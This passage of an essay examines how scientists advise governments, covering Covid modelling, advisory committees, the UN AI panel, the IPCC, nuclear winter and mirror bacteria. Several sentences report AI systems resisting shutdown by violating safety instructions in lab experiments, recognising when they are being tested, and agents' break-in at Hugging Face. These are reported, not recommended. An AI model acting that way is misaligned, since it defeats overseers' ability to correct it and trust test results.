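The dates also allow a more modest interpretation. The modelling committee had given the government a similar estimate of deaths two weeks earlier. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, it was clear by 13 March that Britain had several times more cases than officials had estimated, and that only slowing the virus risked overwhelming hospitals. Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's chief adviser, told MPs in 2021 that he and colleagues had decided that weekend that the plan had to change. Italy was already in lockdown, and television news was showing its hospitals.

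The government would therefore probably have ordered a lockdown without the report, though perhaps a few days later. Infections were doubling about every three or four days, so a delay of that length would have roughly doubled the number of people infected when the lockdown began. The report also gave ministers a document to cite when they asked the public to stay at home. It may have influenced the United States too, where Ferguson held no post. President Trump issued guidelines against gatherings on 16 March and later cited the figure of 2.2 million deaths, so publication alone could bring an estimate to the White House's attention.

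Some scientists were also slow to support a lockdown. The Institute for Government notes the inquiry's finding that Patrick Vallance, then the chief scientific adviser, and others were wrong to advise against an early one. The inquiry estimated that locking down one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that this estimate comes from Ferguson's own team. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, who have long criticised the official advice, object that the inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact. They are right that nobody can observe what would have happened with an earlier lockdown, and it would have been better to have another team check the figure. The broader conclusion that delay led to more deaths is safer, because it relies only on the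 fact that infections were doubling quickly.

### What the inquiry found about the advice

Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, has criticised the range of advice that ministers heard, most sharply for the years before the pandemic. Her first report, published in 2024, covered how Britain had prepared. According to the inquiry's summary, *Report and Recommendations In Brief*, ministers did not receive a broad enough range of scientific advice and often failed to challenge what they did receive, and advisers lacked the freedom to express different opinions. Civil Service World's *Groupthink and churn fuelled UK government's poor pandemic response* reports that she blamed experts as well as civil servants and ministers for thinking alike about the threats.

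Hallett's second report, from November 2025, covers decisions during the pandemic and is less critical of SAGE. She found that SAGE gave high-quality advice at extreme speed, but that the government had not clearly stated its objectives. A modeller can estimate how many deaths each policy would cause, but can't say which policy is best unless ministers decide how much they care about schools, hospitals and jobs as well. Hallett also criticised the Covid Taskforce, the officials who supported ministers, for being closed to outside voices, and recommended that SAGE recruit experts openly.

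Open recruitment would help academics whom the chief scientific adviser doesn't already know, but it might not help those who disagree with the majority after joining. SAGE's minutes generally record an agreed position without naming who disagreed. This makes the advice easier to use, but readers can more easily miss the disagreement. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre observes that nobody knows how much dissent there was in the meetings.

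Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, complain that Hallett did not explore why advisers left mistaken assumptions unchallenged. In Trust the Evidence's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, they add that many of her ideas for reform came from the people who shaped the original advice. Heneghan and Jefferson also say they had been pushed aside for criticising the prevailing view.

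Johnson did, however, consult Heneghan among other experts in September 2020, when SAGE was recommending a short lockdown. Johnson chose weaker restrictions, and Hallett concluded that a short lockdown then might have shortened or even prevented the national one in November. A wider range of advice can therefore make a decision worse as well as better, because a minister who would rather not act can often find a qualified person who agrees.

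Some academics chose to criticise the government from outside. In May 2020 David King, a former chief scientific adviser, set up Independent SAGE, a group that met in public and often attacked government policy. Its members could speak freely, but they did not receive the confidential data given to the official committee.

### Moving into government

Jason Matheny went from academic work on human extinction to a senior post in the White House, further than almost anyone else in this field. In 2007 he published a paper in *Risk Analysis* on whether reducing the risk of extinction would be cost-effective, and he also worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He joined IARPA, the agency that funds research for American intelligence services, in 2009 and directed it from 2015 to 2018. There he could fund research he considered useful instead of just recommending it. One programme he managed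 ran a tournament in which thousands of people forecast world events, so researchers could learn who predicted well.

Matheny then founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. He joined the White House in 2021 as a senior official for technology and national security, and became president of RAND in July 2022. He led RAND when it wrote the assessment of catastrophic risks that Congress had ordered.

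His career fits Haas's account of how a network of experts can keep influencing policy once its members get government posts. Researchers at the Georgetown centre had argued for limits on selling chipmaking machines to China. Several of the centre's staff joined the Biden administration, which imposed such limits in October 2022. Officials who worried about Chinese weapons had their own reasons to want the limits, so it isn't clear how much the research added. But some of the people who knew the research best now worked in government and could quickly answer questions about it.

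Most academics who try working in government start in much more junior posts. Since 1973, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run policy fellowships that place scientists and engineers, mostly with doctorates, in congressional offices and federal agencies, usually for a year at first. Scientific societies pay for many of the congressional fellows. A fellow may draft questions for a hearing, meet lobbyists and explain a technical bill to a senator who has little time to read it. The office gets an expert almost free, and the fellow learns how government works and may be offered a permanent job.

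The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, applies the same idea to AI, biosecurity and other new technologies. It trains fellows and pays them while they work in Congress, an agency or a think tank. Most of its early money came from Open Philanthropy, which led to a public argument about who should pay for expertise in government.

### The dispute over who pays

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, through Horizon, was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some worked for senators who were drafting AI legislation. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention to distant catastrophes and away from present harms such as biased software. They also suspected that rules meant to prevent catastrophes, such as required licences for the most powerful models, would favour large companies that could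 afford to comply. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 added to this suspicion.

Horizon replied that its fellowships did not pursue particular policies and that its funders did not choose the fellows or their placements. Its supporters could also cite the AAAS, which had used outside money for decades, but that precedent is open to similar criticism. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies had helped to fund a special group of AAAS fellows who worked on AI in the Senate.

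Politico's reporting is good evidence of who paid the fellows and where they worked, but weaker evidence that they influenced policy, since Congress passed no major AI law that year. Still, the selection of fellows could favour people who already share the donor's concerns. The senator's office should disclose who pays each fellow and have a second person check the fellow's work on subjects the donor cares about.

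Politico had made a similar case about Britain in September 2023. Less than six months after the white paper, which contained four words on existential risk, the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced an AI safety summit and set up a taskforce with £100 million. Politico attributed much of the change to effective altruists and people sympathetic to them. The taskforce's chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, had written a widely read article about "God-like AI" and invested in AI companies, including Anthropic. Effective altruist donors funded three of the taskforce's four new partner organisations. One of its two researchers was David Krueger, then at Cambridge, who had a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy and called himself "EA-adjacent".

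According to the same article, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was arranging a secondment of one day a week to the technology department before the summit, and was already advising several of its teams informally. Her think tank had presented a paper on regulating advanced AI at a Downing Street meeting attended by the Prime Minister's special advisers. A researcher with only a published paper would have had trouble getting that meeting.

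Luke Kemp, a researcher affiliated with the Cambridge centre, had reservations about such arrangements. He thought people with deep connections to the bodies they are trying to regulate could not expect others to trust them as objective scholars. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute wanted the government to listen more to communities that AI already affects.

The people and organisations in the article disputed different parts of it:

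- The government denied that effective altruism had the influence claimed. It added that Matt Clifford, who was helping to prepare the summit, was not part of the core movement.
- Whittlestone said that she shared the concern about companies dominating the discussion, and had been asking for more independent experts at the summit for that reason.
- Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Michael Levine, said that many of its grantees supported strong regulation over the industry's objections.

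Politico's claim that effective altruists broadly want superintelligent AI "at all costs" is hard to reconcile with its own report that an organisation linked to the movement wrote the letter calling for a pause. Its evidence on posts and grants is much stronger. But Sunak had also met the heads of the leading AI companies, and ChatGPT had made AI hard for any prime minister to ignore. Haydn Belfield of the Cambridge centre, who identifies as an effective altruist, doubted that existential-risk groups had become any better at lobbying: "I just think the world's gotten worse." Perhaps the network mattered most because its members could suggest people and supply papers when Sunak wanted them.

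### American committees since 2025

Academics' access also depends on the government continuing to want their advice. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires federal committees of outside experts to be balanced, and the public can attend many of their meetings. In February 2025 President Trump issued an executive order to shrink the federal bureaucracy, and agencies began closing committees. *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, a *Nature* analysis published in Scientific American, counted more than 100 closures of panels that advised science agencies. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counted 150 in 2025, according to WYSO. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice* gave about 160 for the whole government. These totals are hard to reconcile, probably because the three sources counted at different times and defined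 science panels differently.

The health department closed 77 committees in 2025, up from two in the previous fiscal year. It had started with 273, according to Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*. The department held 91 open committee meetings, down from an average of 255 a year over the previous ten years. The National Science Foundation closed 14 of its 52 committees, and NASA closed 6 of its 11. The Department of Energy replaced six specialised committees with a single one. The eliminated committees included one on hospital infections and one on long COVID, which never met.

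The White House called the committees redundant, unnecessary or ineffective, and some probably were. Carrie Wolinetz, who ran several panels at the National Institutes of Health, agrees that committees can outlive their purpose and that agencies should review them regularly. But Bloomberg Law found that the administration closed almost a third of the committees against the advice of the agencies that oversaw them, and those agencies were well placed to know which ones they used.

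Agencies can close committees they set up themselves, but they can't easily close those Congress created, as the American Institute of Physics explains. The law protects members less. Congress founded the National Science Board in 1950 and staggered its members' six-year terms to avoid complete turnover. On 24 April 2026, the Trump administration dismissed all 22 members by email, according to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*.

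Other committees survived with new members. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines and chose replacements, some of whom had a history of vaccine scepticism. A federal judge temporarily blocked the new appointments in March 2026, finding that they probably broke the rule requiring balanced membership. Kennedy also named eight new members to the task force that decides which preventive care Americans receive free (Reuters, *Health Secretary Kennedy adds 8 new members to key health committee*). The Environmental Protection Agency's science board returned with 11 fewer members, and several of its current members come from the chemical industry, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

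University scientists now hold a smaller share of seats on the committees closest to the President and his cabinet. Of the first 13 members of the President's science council, only the physicist John Martinis worked at a university. Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* gives 7 academics out of 13 for Trump's first term and 19 out of 28 under Biden. (Taylor counts 8 out of 15 for the first term, apparently because he includes everyone who served.) Rigzone's *Chevron, Cheniere Reps Join DOE SEAB Board* lists 20 new members of the Energy Secretary's advisory board. Nearly all are current or former executives, and only Steve Koonin of Stanford's Hoover Institution is listed with a university affiliation.

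The administration still consults some academics. The Air Force's board gained 14 members from universities, laboratories and defence companies in July 2026. The Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, also picked five researchers who had challenged the scientific consensus on climate change and had them review the science in private. Two groups sued over the panel's secrecy, and a court ruled in their favour in January 2026. Academics who agree with a minister can have excellent access while the normal committees close, but other scientists have good reason to discount the resulting advice.

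Some dismissed advisers have continued their work outside government. Former members of the Census Bureau's scientific committee formed an independent committee and published recommendations. The Union of Concerned Scientists is convening former advisers on clean air and children's health, and offers a toolkit for others who want to do the same. These groups can criticise an agency freely, but the agency does not have to share unpublished data with them or answer their reports. The clean air group hopes that a later administration will use its work.

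## International scientific panels

International scientific panels review the existing research on a subject and tell every government at once what it shows. They belong to the United Nations or to nearly 200 governments, so a president can't close one as he can close his own government's expert committees. He can only leave it, refuse to fund it or ignore its reports. The panels' mandates usually require reports that are relevant to policy but don't recommend any. If such a panel studied pandemics, the epidemiologist would have to act as an honest broker on it. She could tell health ministries how many more infections respirators prevent than surgical masks, but not tell them to buy respirators.

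### How the climate panel writes a report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988, is the usual model. Governments are its members, and scientists write its reports, mostly unpaid. A major report goes through these steps:

1. Scientists propose an outline, and governments agree it chapter by chapter.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of elected scientists chooses among them.
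3. The authors assess the published research and write a first draft, which other experts review.
4. Governments and experts review a second draft, and the authors record a response to every comment.
5. Government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They accept the full report without rewriting it.

A team of 234 authors addressed more than 78,000 review comments for the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change. Reviewing is the easiest way for academics to take part, because they can register by declaring their expertise and don't need a government to nominate them.

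Delegates approve the summary by consensus, so one government can hold up a sentence for hours. The scientists who wrote the full report attend and can reject changes that contradict their chapters. This makes it much easier for governments to remove a finding or make it vague than to invent one. In April 2014, for example, governments removed graphs that grouped countries by income and showed whose emissions were growing. The graphs stayed in the full report, but few ministers read it. But because every government has agreed to every sentence that remains in the summary, none can easily dispute one at the next climate negotiation.

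The procedure is slow. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, puts the IPCC's cycle at six to seven years and notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The atmosphere changes slowly enough for this to be tolerable, but AI changes faster. Seven years before the UN published its first scientific report on AI, the best language models had trouble keeping a page of text coherent.

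### The UN panel on AI

A temporary UN advisory body proposed a scientific panel on AI in 2024, and the General Assembly established it by consensus on 26 August 2025. Academics worked on its design before it was established. Virginia Dignum, a professor at Umeå University in Sweden, sat on the advisory body. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recommended a mandate and working arrangements, and was revised to fit the draft resolution that diplomats were discussing in March 2025.

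Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. By his account, the bloc wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides couldn't agree, so they adopted a vague resolution that left the panel to write its own rules. In the IPCC, member governments decide such rules together.

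António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed 40 members for the UN's scientific panel on AI from more than 2,600 applicants. The General Assembly appointed them for a term from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in his field, and Ressa is a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

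The members then had less than four months to produce a report. They met in person once, for three days, and held more than 60 meetings online. UN staff helped with drafting and editing, but the panel's *FAQ* states that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval. Governments didn't approve the text either. The panel treated the report as a basis for wider consultation with outside experts, whereas the IPCC consults them before publishing a report.

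A slower review would probably have caught some mistakes. The body of the report says that roughly 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The executive summary says "over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945 are new" and does not mention the United States. The figure is minor, but many ministers will read only the summary.

### What the panel concluded about catastrophe

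The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned in its preliminary report of 1 July that AI's abilities are improving faster than methods for managing its risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". AI might help people with little training to carry out cyberattacks or misuse biotechnology. People might also lose control of AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision. The panel cited laboratory experiments in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also noted that leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested, so a good test result may be a poor guide to how a system will behave in use.

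In a statement quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio summarized the panel's conclusion by saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Engineers cannot guarantee that an aircraft won't crash either, but they can estimate how often aircraft do, and the panel had no comparable estimate for AI. The panel also reported that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but that the extent of the risk, including the conditions for a deliberately created pandemic, remains poorly understood.

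The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, so the panel can't assess whether AI in nuclear command systems makes nuclear war more likely. Many researchers on catastrophic risk would rank that question among the most important.

Guterres could give the advice that the panel couldn't. At the launch, he told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). This division of work is sensible, but the public may not notice it, because a newspaper reader would have seen the panel's evidence and Guterres's appeal in the same article.

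The report came out five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The UN intended the report to give delegates a common scientific starting point. There is little public evidence that it changed any government's position. The dialogue has no power to make rules, and a foreign ministry can rarely approve a new position in five days. The second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will be a better test of the report's influence, because governments will have had ten months to read it.

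The panel can also publish short briefs between annual reports. It released the first on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York, in response to that summer's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes Bengio as saying that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The brief itself does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the lack of proof as reassurance.

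A panel that followed the IPCC's timetable would have reported on the break-in around 2032. The briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, as Oweke points out, and the panel released this one as an unedited advance version. But speed was probably worth the extra risk of error, because politicians were already discussing the break-in.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report. Governments agreed to it at the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Britain provided the staff. The interim edition appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report covers only general-purpose AI and its risks, whereas the UN panel also has to assess AI's benefits for health, farming and schools.

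| | IPCC | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Hundreds of scientists, mostly nominated by governments | 40 members whom the General Assembly appointed | About 100 experts under one chair |
| Governments' part in the text | They review it and approve the summary line by line | None | Their nominees comment, but the chair decides |
| Time per report | Six to seven years | Under four months for the first, then yearly | About a year, with short updates in between |
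| Main use so far | Shared basis for climate negotiations | Background for the Geneva dialogue | Background for AI summits and for the UN panel |

The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations nominated representatives. Through these representatives, governments can object to the text before publication but cannot veto it. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim edition, states that the chair has ultimate responsibility for the text. The chair can therefore report a disagreement instead of negotiating a consensus. The 2025 edition did this for loss of control over AI, reporting that some experts thought it implausible, others likely, and others unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

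Governments found the International AI Safety Report easy to set aside. It came out just before the Paris summit of February 2025, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The report did not have the US government's agreement, which an IPCC summary would have needed.

The UN panel has made more visible use of the International AI Safety Report. It cites the 2026 edition's warning that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, and its description of the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must act before the evidence is clear or wait until it may be too late. Because the UN panel's report relies partly on the International AI Safety Report and both have the same chair, a government should not count them as independent confirmation of each other.

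### The dispute over independence

Four of the UN panel's forty members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke. SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*, a Slovak news agency report, names two people with such jobs: Joëlle Barral, who heads research and engineering at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal researcher at a Microsoft laboratory. By contrast, the EU's *Article 10 Independence, impartiality and objectivity* (2025) bars employees of AI providers from the scientific panel that helps the EU enforce its AI law, along with anyone whose contract with a provider could affect their independence.

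There is a reasonable case for including company researchers on the panel. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, by the panel's figures, and much of what they know about these models is not public. But the panel may consult outside experts whenever it wishes, so it could have questioned company employees as witnesses without giving them a say in its conclusions.

Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine supported the panel but feared a conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated.

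The General Assembly created the panel without giving it a budget of its own. At a press conference in February 2026, a South African journalist asked Guterres how an organisation that was running out of money would support it. He replied that there would be many ways to find funding. The preliminary report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund whose money comes from the technology industry, but does not state how much each gave.

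Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that the report also omits the donors' conditions and the members' declarations of interest. They do not take this as evidence that anyone has captured the panel. They want it to publish the missing information, set up a committee to manage conflicts and exclude members from work in which they have an interest. They note that the European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a committee review them. Dignum's criticism carries some weight because she helped to recommend creating the panel.

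Tucker and colleagues also object that the report hides disagreement, although the panel's mandate requires it to document disagreement. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably meaning "unanimous"), and no member has to endorse every point. The report does describe conflicting studies. Employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, for instance, while Danish data show almost no effect. But it doesn't show how the forty members differ in interpreting such evidence. This omission matters most for catastrophic harm, where data are scarce and the conclusion depends heavily on judgment.

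Another complaint is that the report gives too much space to catastrophic risk and the most advanced AI, and too little to existing harms, in line with the research interests of prominent panel members. This is truer of the press coverage than of the report itself. Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026) led with catastrophe, while most of the report's seven subject chapters concern matters such as employment, schools, elections and child safety. But the panel has not explained how it chose its priorities, so outsiders cannot settle the question. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, doubts that any method could settle it, because deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is partly a political choice.

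On 25 September 2026 the British newspaper Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*). No other news organisation seems to have confirmed the acknowledgement.

At least one indirect tie between Bengio and AI companies is public. LawZero, the non-profit organisation he helps to lead, started in 2025 with money from donors who included Jaan Tallinn, an early backer of Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy, an early backer of OpenAI. Both donors have also funded work on the dangers of AI for years, so if their money influenced Bengio, it would more plausibly make him emphasise catastrophe than soften his criticism of the companies.

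The UN generally answers such concerns by saying that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. Guterres told the members at their first meeting that these safeguards would help keep their advice impartial (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The members add in their report that each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. But a researcher at Google can know what would embarrass the company without being instructed. Publishing the members' declarations of interest would answer the critics better than another promise, and would cost almost nothing.

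### The UN panel on nuclear war

The UN had not studied the effects of nuclear war comprehensively since 1988. In 2023 the scientific advisers to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, among them the Princeton physicist Zia Mian, recommended a new study. Ireland and New Zealand then proposed a resolution in the General Assembly. In the committee vote on 1 November 2024, 144 countries supported it, 30 abstained, and France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against.

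Britain objected, broadly, that everybody already knows nuclear war would be devastating and that another panel would not bring disarmament closer. The effects on the cities hit are well known, but much less is known about the effects elsewhere. Burning cities could send smoke high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. In 2022 researchers led by Lili Xia estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people. Modellers at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, had found that a smaller war would send up far less smoke than others had calculated. A government that expects to stay neutral needs to know who is right to decide how much grain to store.

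Guterres appointed 21 experts to the nuclear war panel in July 2025. Their fields range from radiation and climate to agriculture and public health, and like the AI panel's members they serve in a personal capacity. They are due to report to the General Assembly in 2027. Their main task under the resolution is to study the effects of a nuclear war, not its likelihood. Since the AI panel has to avoid military matters, neither body is well placed to study how AI could start a nuclear war.

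### Steering a panel or ignoring it

Governments have more reason to use a report when they have asked for it. In 2015 they invited the IPCC to study the effects of 1.5°C of warming. The report came out in 2018, and Britain's official climate advisers drew on it the next year when they recommended cutting net emissions to zero by 2050. Parliament adopted the target within weeks. Britain might have tightened its target anyway, but its officials had approved the report's summary, which made it hard for ministers to dismiss the science as irrelevant.

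Governments that steer a panel can also weaken it, as they did in 2014 when they had graphs removed from an IPCC summary. They can also leave a panel they have helped to steer. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC, although American officials had helped to approve its summaries for more than thirty years.

The AI panel has the opposite problem, because no government can delete its warning about catastrophe but none has agreed to it either. The reaction of the United States matters most, since it has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters, and its government has little sympathy for the UN's role. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that his country rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The panel has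 no such powers, but an administration that dislikes UN governance of AI is unlikely to seek the UN's advice.

These panels could combine some benefits of both arrangements. Governments could suggest questions and promise a written reply to each report within a few months, while the scientists kept control of the text. British ministers already answer select committees on roughly these terms. A government could still disagree about the danger, but it would have to give its reasons in public.

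## Books, open letters and collective warnings

Anyone can publish a warning, without the invitation that academics need to join an international panel. Voters may read it and press their representatives to act. Journalists may ask a minister about it, and officials then have to learn the subject quickly. Occasionally the decision-maker reads it. In 1998 President Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, a thriller by the journalist Richard Preston about an engineered virus in New York, and asked officials whether such an attack was possible. Within months he asked Congress to fund a national stockpile of medicines and vaccines. His officials had worried about biological weapons for years, so the novel probably hastened the decision more than it caused it.

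The table is a rough comparison of the forms a public warning can take.

| | Reach | Precision | Cost to reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular book | Usually small, but a bestseller can find readers for years | High, though most officials will know only a summary | Colleagues may start to see the author as a populariser |
| Opinion article | Wide for a day or two | Room for one request and little evidence | Low on one's own subject, higher outside it |
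| Mass letter | Very wide if famous people sign | Low, because every signatory must accept the text | Small for each person, who also has to answer for the other signatories |
| Joint scientific paper | Small, unless journalists take it up | High | Low if the findings hold up, and shared if they don't |

An open letter usually becomes less precise as more people sign it. A few epidemiologists can agree on a type of respirator, but thousands of scientists can probably agree only that governments should prepare better for pandemics. That may put the subject on the agenda, but it doesn't help the official who has to write the specification for respirators.

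### Nuclear winter

In 1983 Carl Sagan and his colleagues used almost all of these forms within a few months. Sagan, an astronomer at Cornell, was probably the best-known scientist in the United States because of his television series *Cosmos*. He, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack calculated that smoke from burning cities after a nuclear war of about 5,000 megatons could lower average land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. They thought that even 100 megatons on cities, less than 1 per cent of the world's arsenals, might be enough to cause freezing.

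About a hundred scientists reviewed the nuclear winter study at a private meeting in April 1983. On 30 October, Sagan described it in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement with a circulation of more than 20 million. A conference in Washington opened the next day, with a satellite link to Soviet scientists in Moscow. The organisers had hired a public relations firm. The study appeared in *Science* on 23 December, so the public heard the conclusion eight weeks before most scientists could read the calculations. Sagan also wrote an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, a journal that officials read, proposing that the superpowers cut their arsenals below the level that could cause a nuclear winter, which he put very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads.

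The calculations used a model of a single column of air, without winds or the warmth of the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from a three-dimensional model that included both. Summer cooling over land was closer to 12°C than 35°C, and they thought "nuclear autumn" was a better description. A fall of 12°C in July would still destroy harvests across the northern hemisphere, but many people heard only that Sagan had been wrong.

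There is some evidence that the warning about nuclear winter reached both leaders. In February 1985 Ronald Reagan told the *New York Times* that many reputable scientists thought no one could win a nuclear war, and compared its effects with those of a volcanic eruption that had brought snow in July. Mikhail Gorbachev said in an interview in 2000 that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act.

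But Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years. He had proposed a defence against missiles in March 1983, and in October, before Sagan's article came out, he wrote in his diary that *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, had left him greatly depressed. Gorbachev was speaking more than a decade after the events, and a failing economy and the Chernobyl accident of 1986 had also influenced him.

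Their decisions also don't closely match what Sagan asked for. The treaty they signed in 1987 abolished a class of missiles that carried about 4 per cent of the two countries' warheads, and tens of thousands of warheads remained. When Congress asked the Defense Department about nuclear winter, officials accepted that it was possible but argued that it strengthened the case for missile defence. Sagan's group probably influenced how leaders talked about nuclear war, but there is little evidence that it affected the size of their arsenals.

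### What mirror bacteria are

The scientists who published a warning about mirror life in December 2024 asked for something much narrower, which makes their warning a useful comparison. Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth uses left-handed amino acids to make proteins and right-handed sugars to make DNA. A mirror bacterium would be an ordinary bacterium with all of these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse too many molecules at once.

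Mirror bacteria could be dangerous because their reversed molecules fit normal ones poorly. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues explain in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) that immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules. Animals' immune cells also cut up foreign proteins and display the pieces, which helps the body make antibodies, but mirror proteins resist being cut. Bacteria regularly get into the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system normally clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they could multiply until they killed the host, even without any special ability to cause disease.

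Outside the body, the viruses that kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many other predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have less to eat because they could not use most natural sugars, but some nutrients have no handedness, and the common gut bacterium *E. coli* can already grow on these.

Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Scientists might design the bacteria to depend on a chemical found only in laboratories, but evolution or someone who wanted a weapon could remove that dependence.

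To make a mirror bacterium, scientists would first have to learn how to assemble an ordinary bacterium from non-living parts, and then make mirror versions of all the parts. Estimates of how long this would take are generally 10 to 30 years. But George Church, one of the warning's 38 authors, has suggested that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from published work, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*.

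### From a research goal to a warning

Scientists warned about mirror organisms in *Science* in 1992, with little effect. In 2019, participants in a workshop at the US National Science Foundation recommended funding research on creating them, hoping to learn how life began and to use mirror microbes to make drugs, according to Developments Today's *A bold synthetic biology idea is being reconsidered by some of its early supporters*. The foundation then awarded a grant to design and build mirror cells. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, puts the grant at $4 million, while Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* puts it at $3 million. Chinese and European public funders supported related projects.

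In the same year Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later paid for much of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, began funding biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt at MIT. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that someone in the foundation's biosecurity group had suggested looking at mirror life. Another American funder was already paying scientists to work towards mirror cells, and Esvelt's funding allowed him to consider, among other things, whether anyone should make them. A donor interested in catastrophic risk therefore helped to start an inquiry that a research council might not have funded, because mirror organisms did not exist.

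The scientists examined the risks privately before publicising them. The group grew to include immunologists, ecologists and plant scientists, as well as people who had hoped to build mirror bacteria. Most were sceptical at first. By 2024 many participants in the 2019 workshop had changed their minds, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota. Because they were giving up a goal of their own, they were more credible than outsiders would have been. Private discussion also let them change their minds without having to defend earlier public statements, though critics outside the group had no chance to object before publication.

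In December 2024 Adamala and 37 colleagues published a paper in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. Officials and journalists could read the paper in half an hour, and specialists could check the reasoning in the report. Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they were safe. They wanted funders to refuse to support research aimed at creating them, and governments to prevent anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins. They also suggested monitoring purchases of the chemical building blocks. They named research they didn't want to restrict, including work on individual mirror molecules and most research on synthetic cells.

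### The meetings that followed

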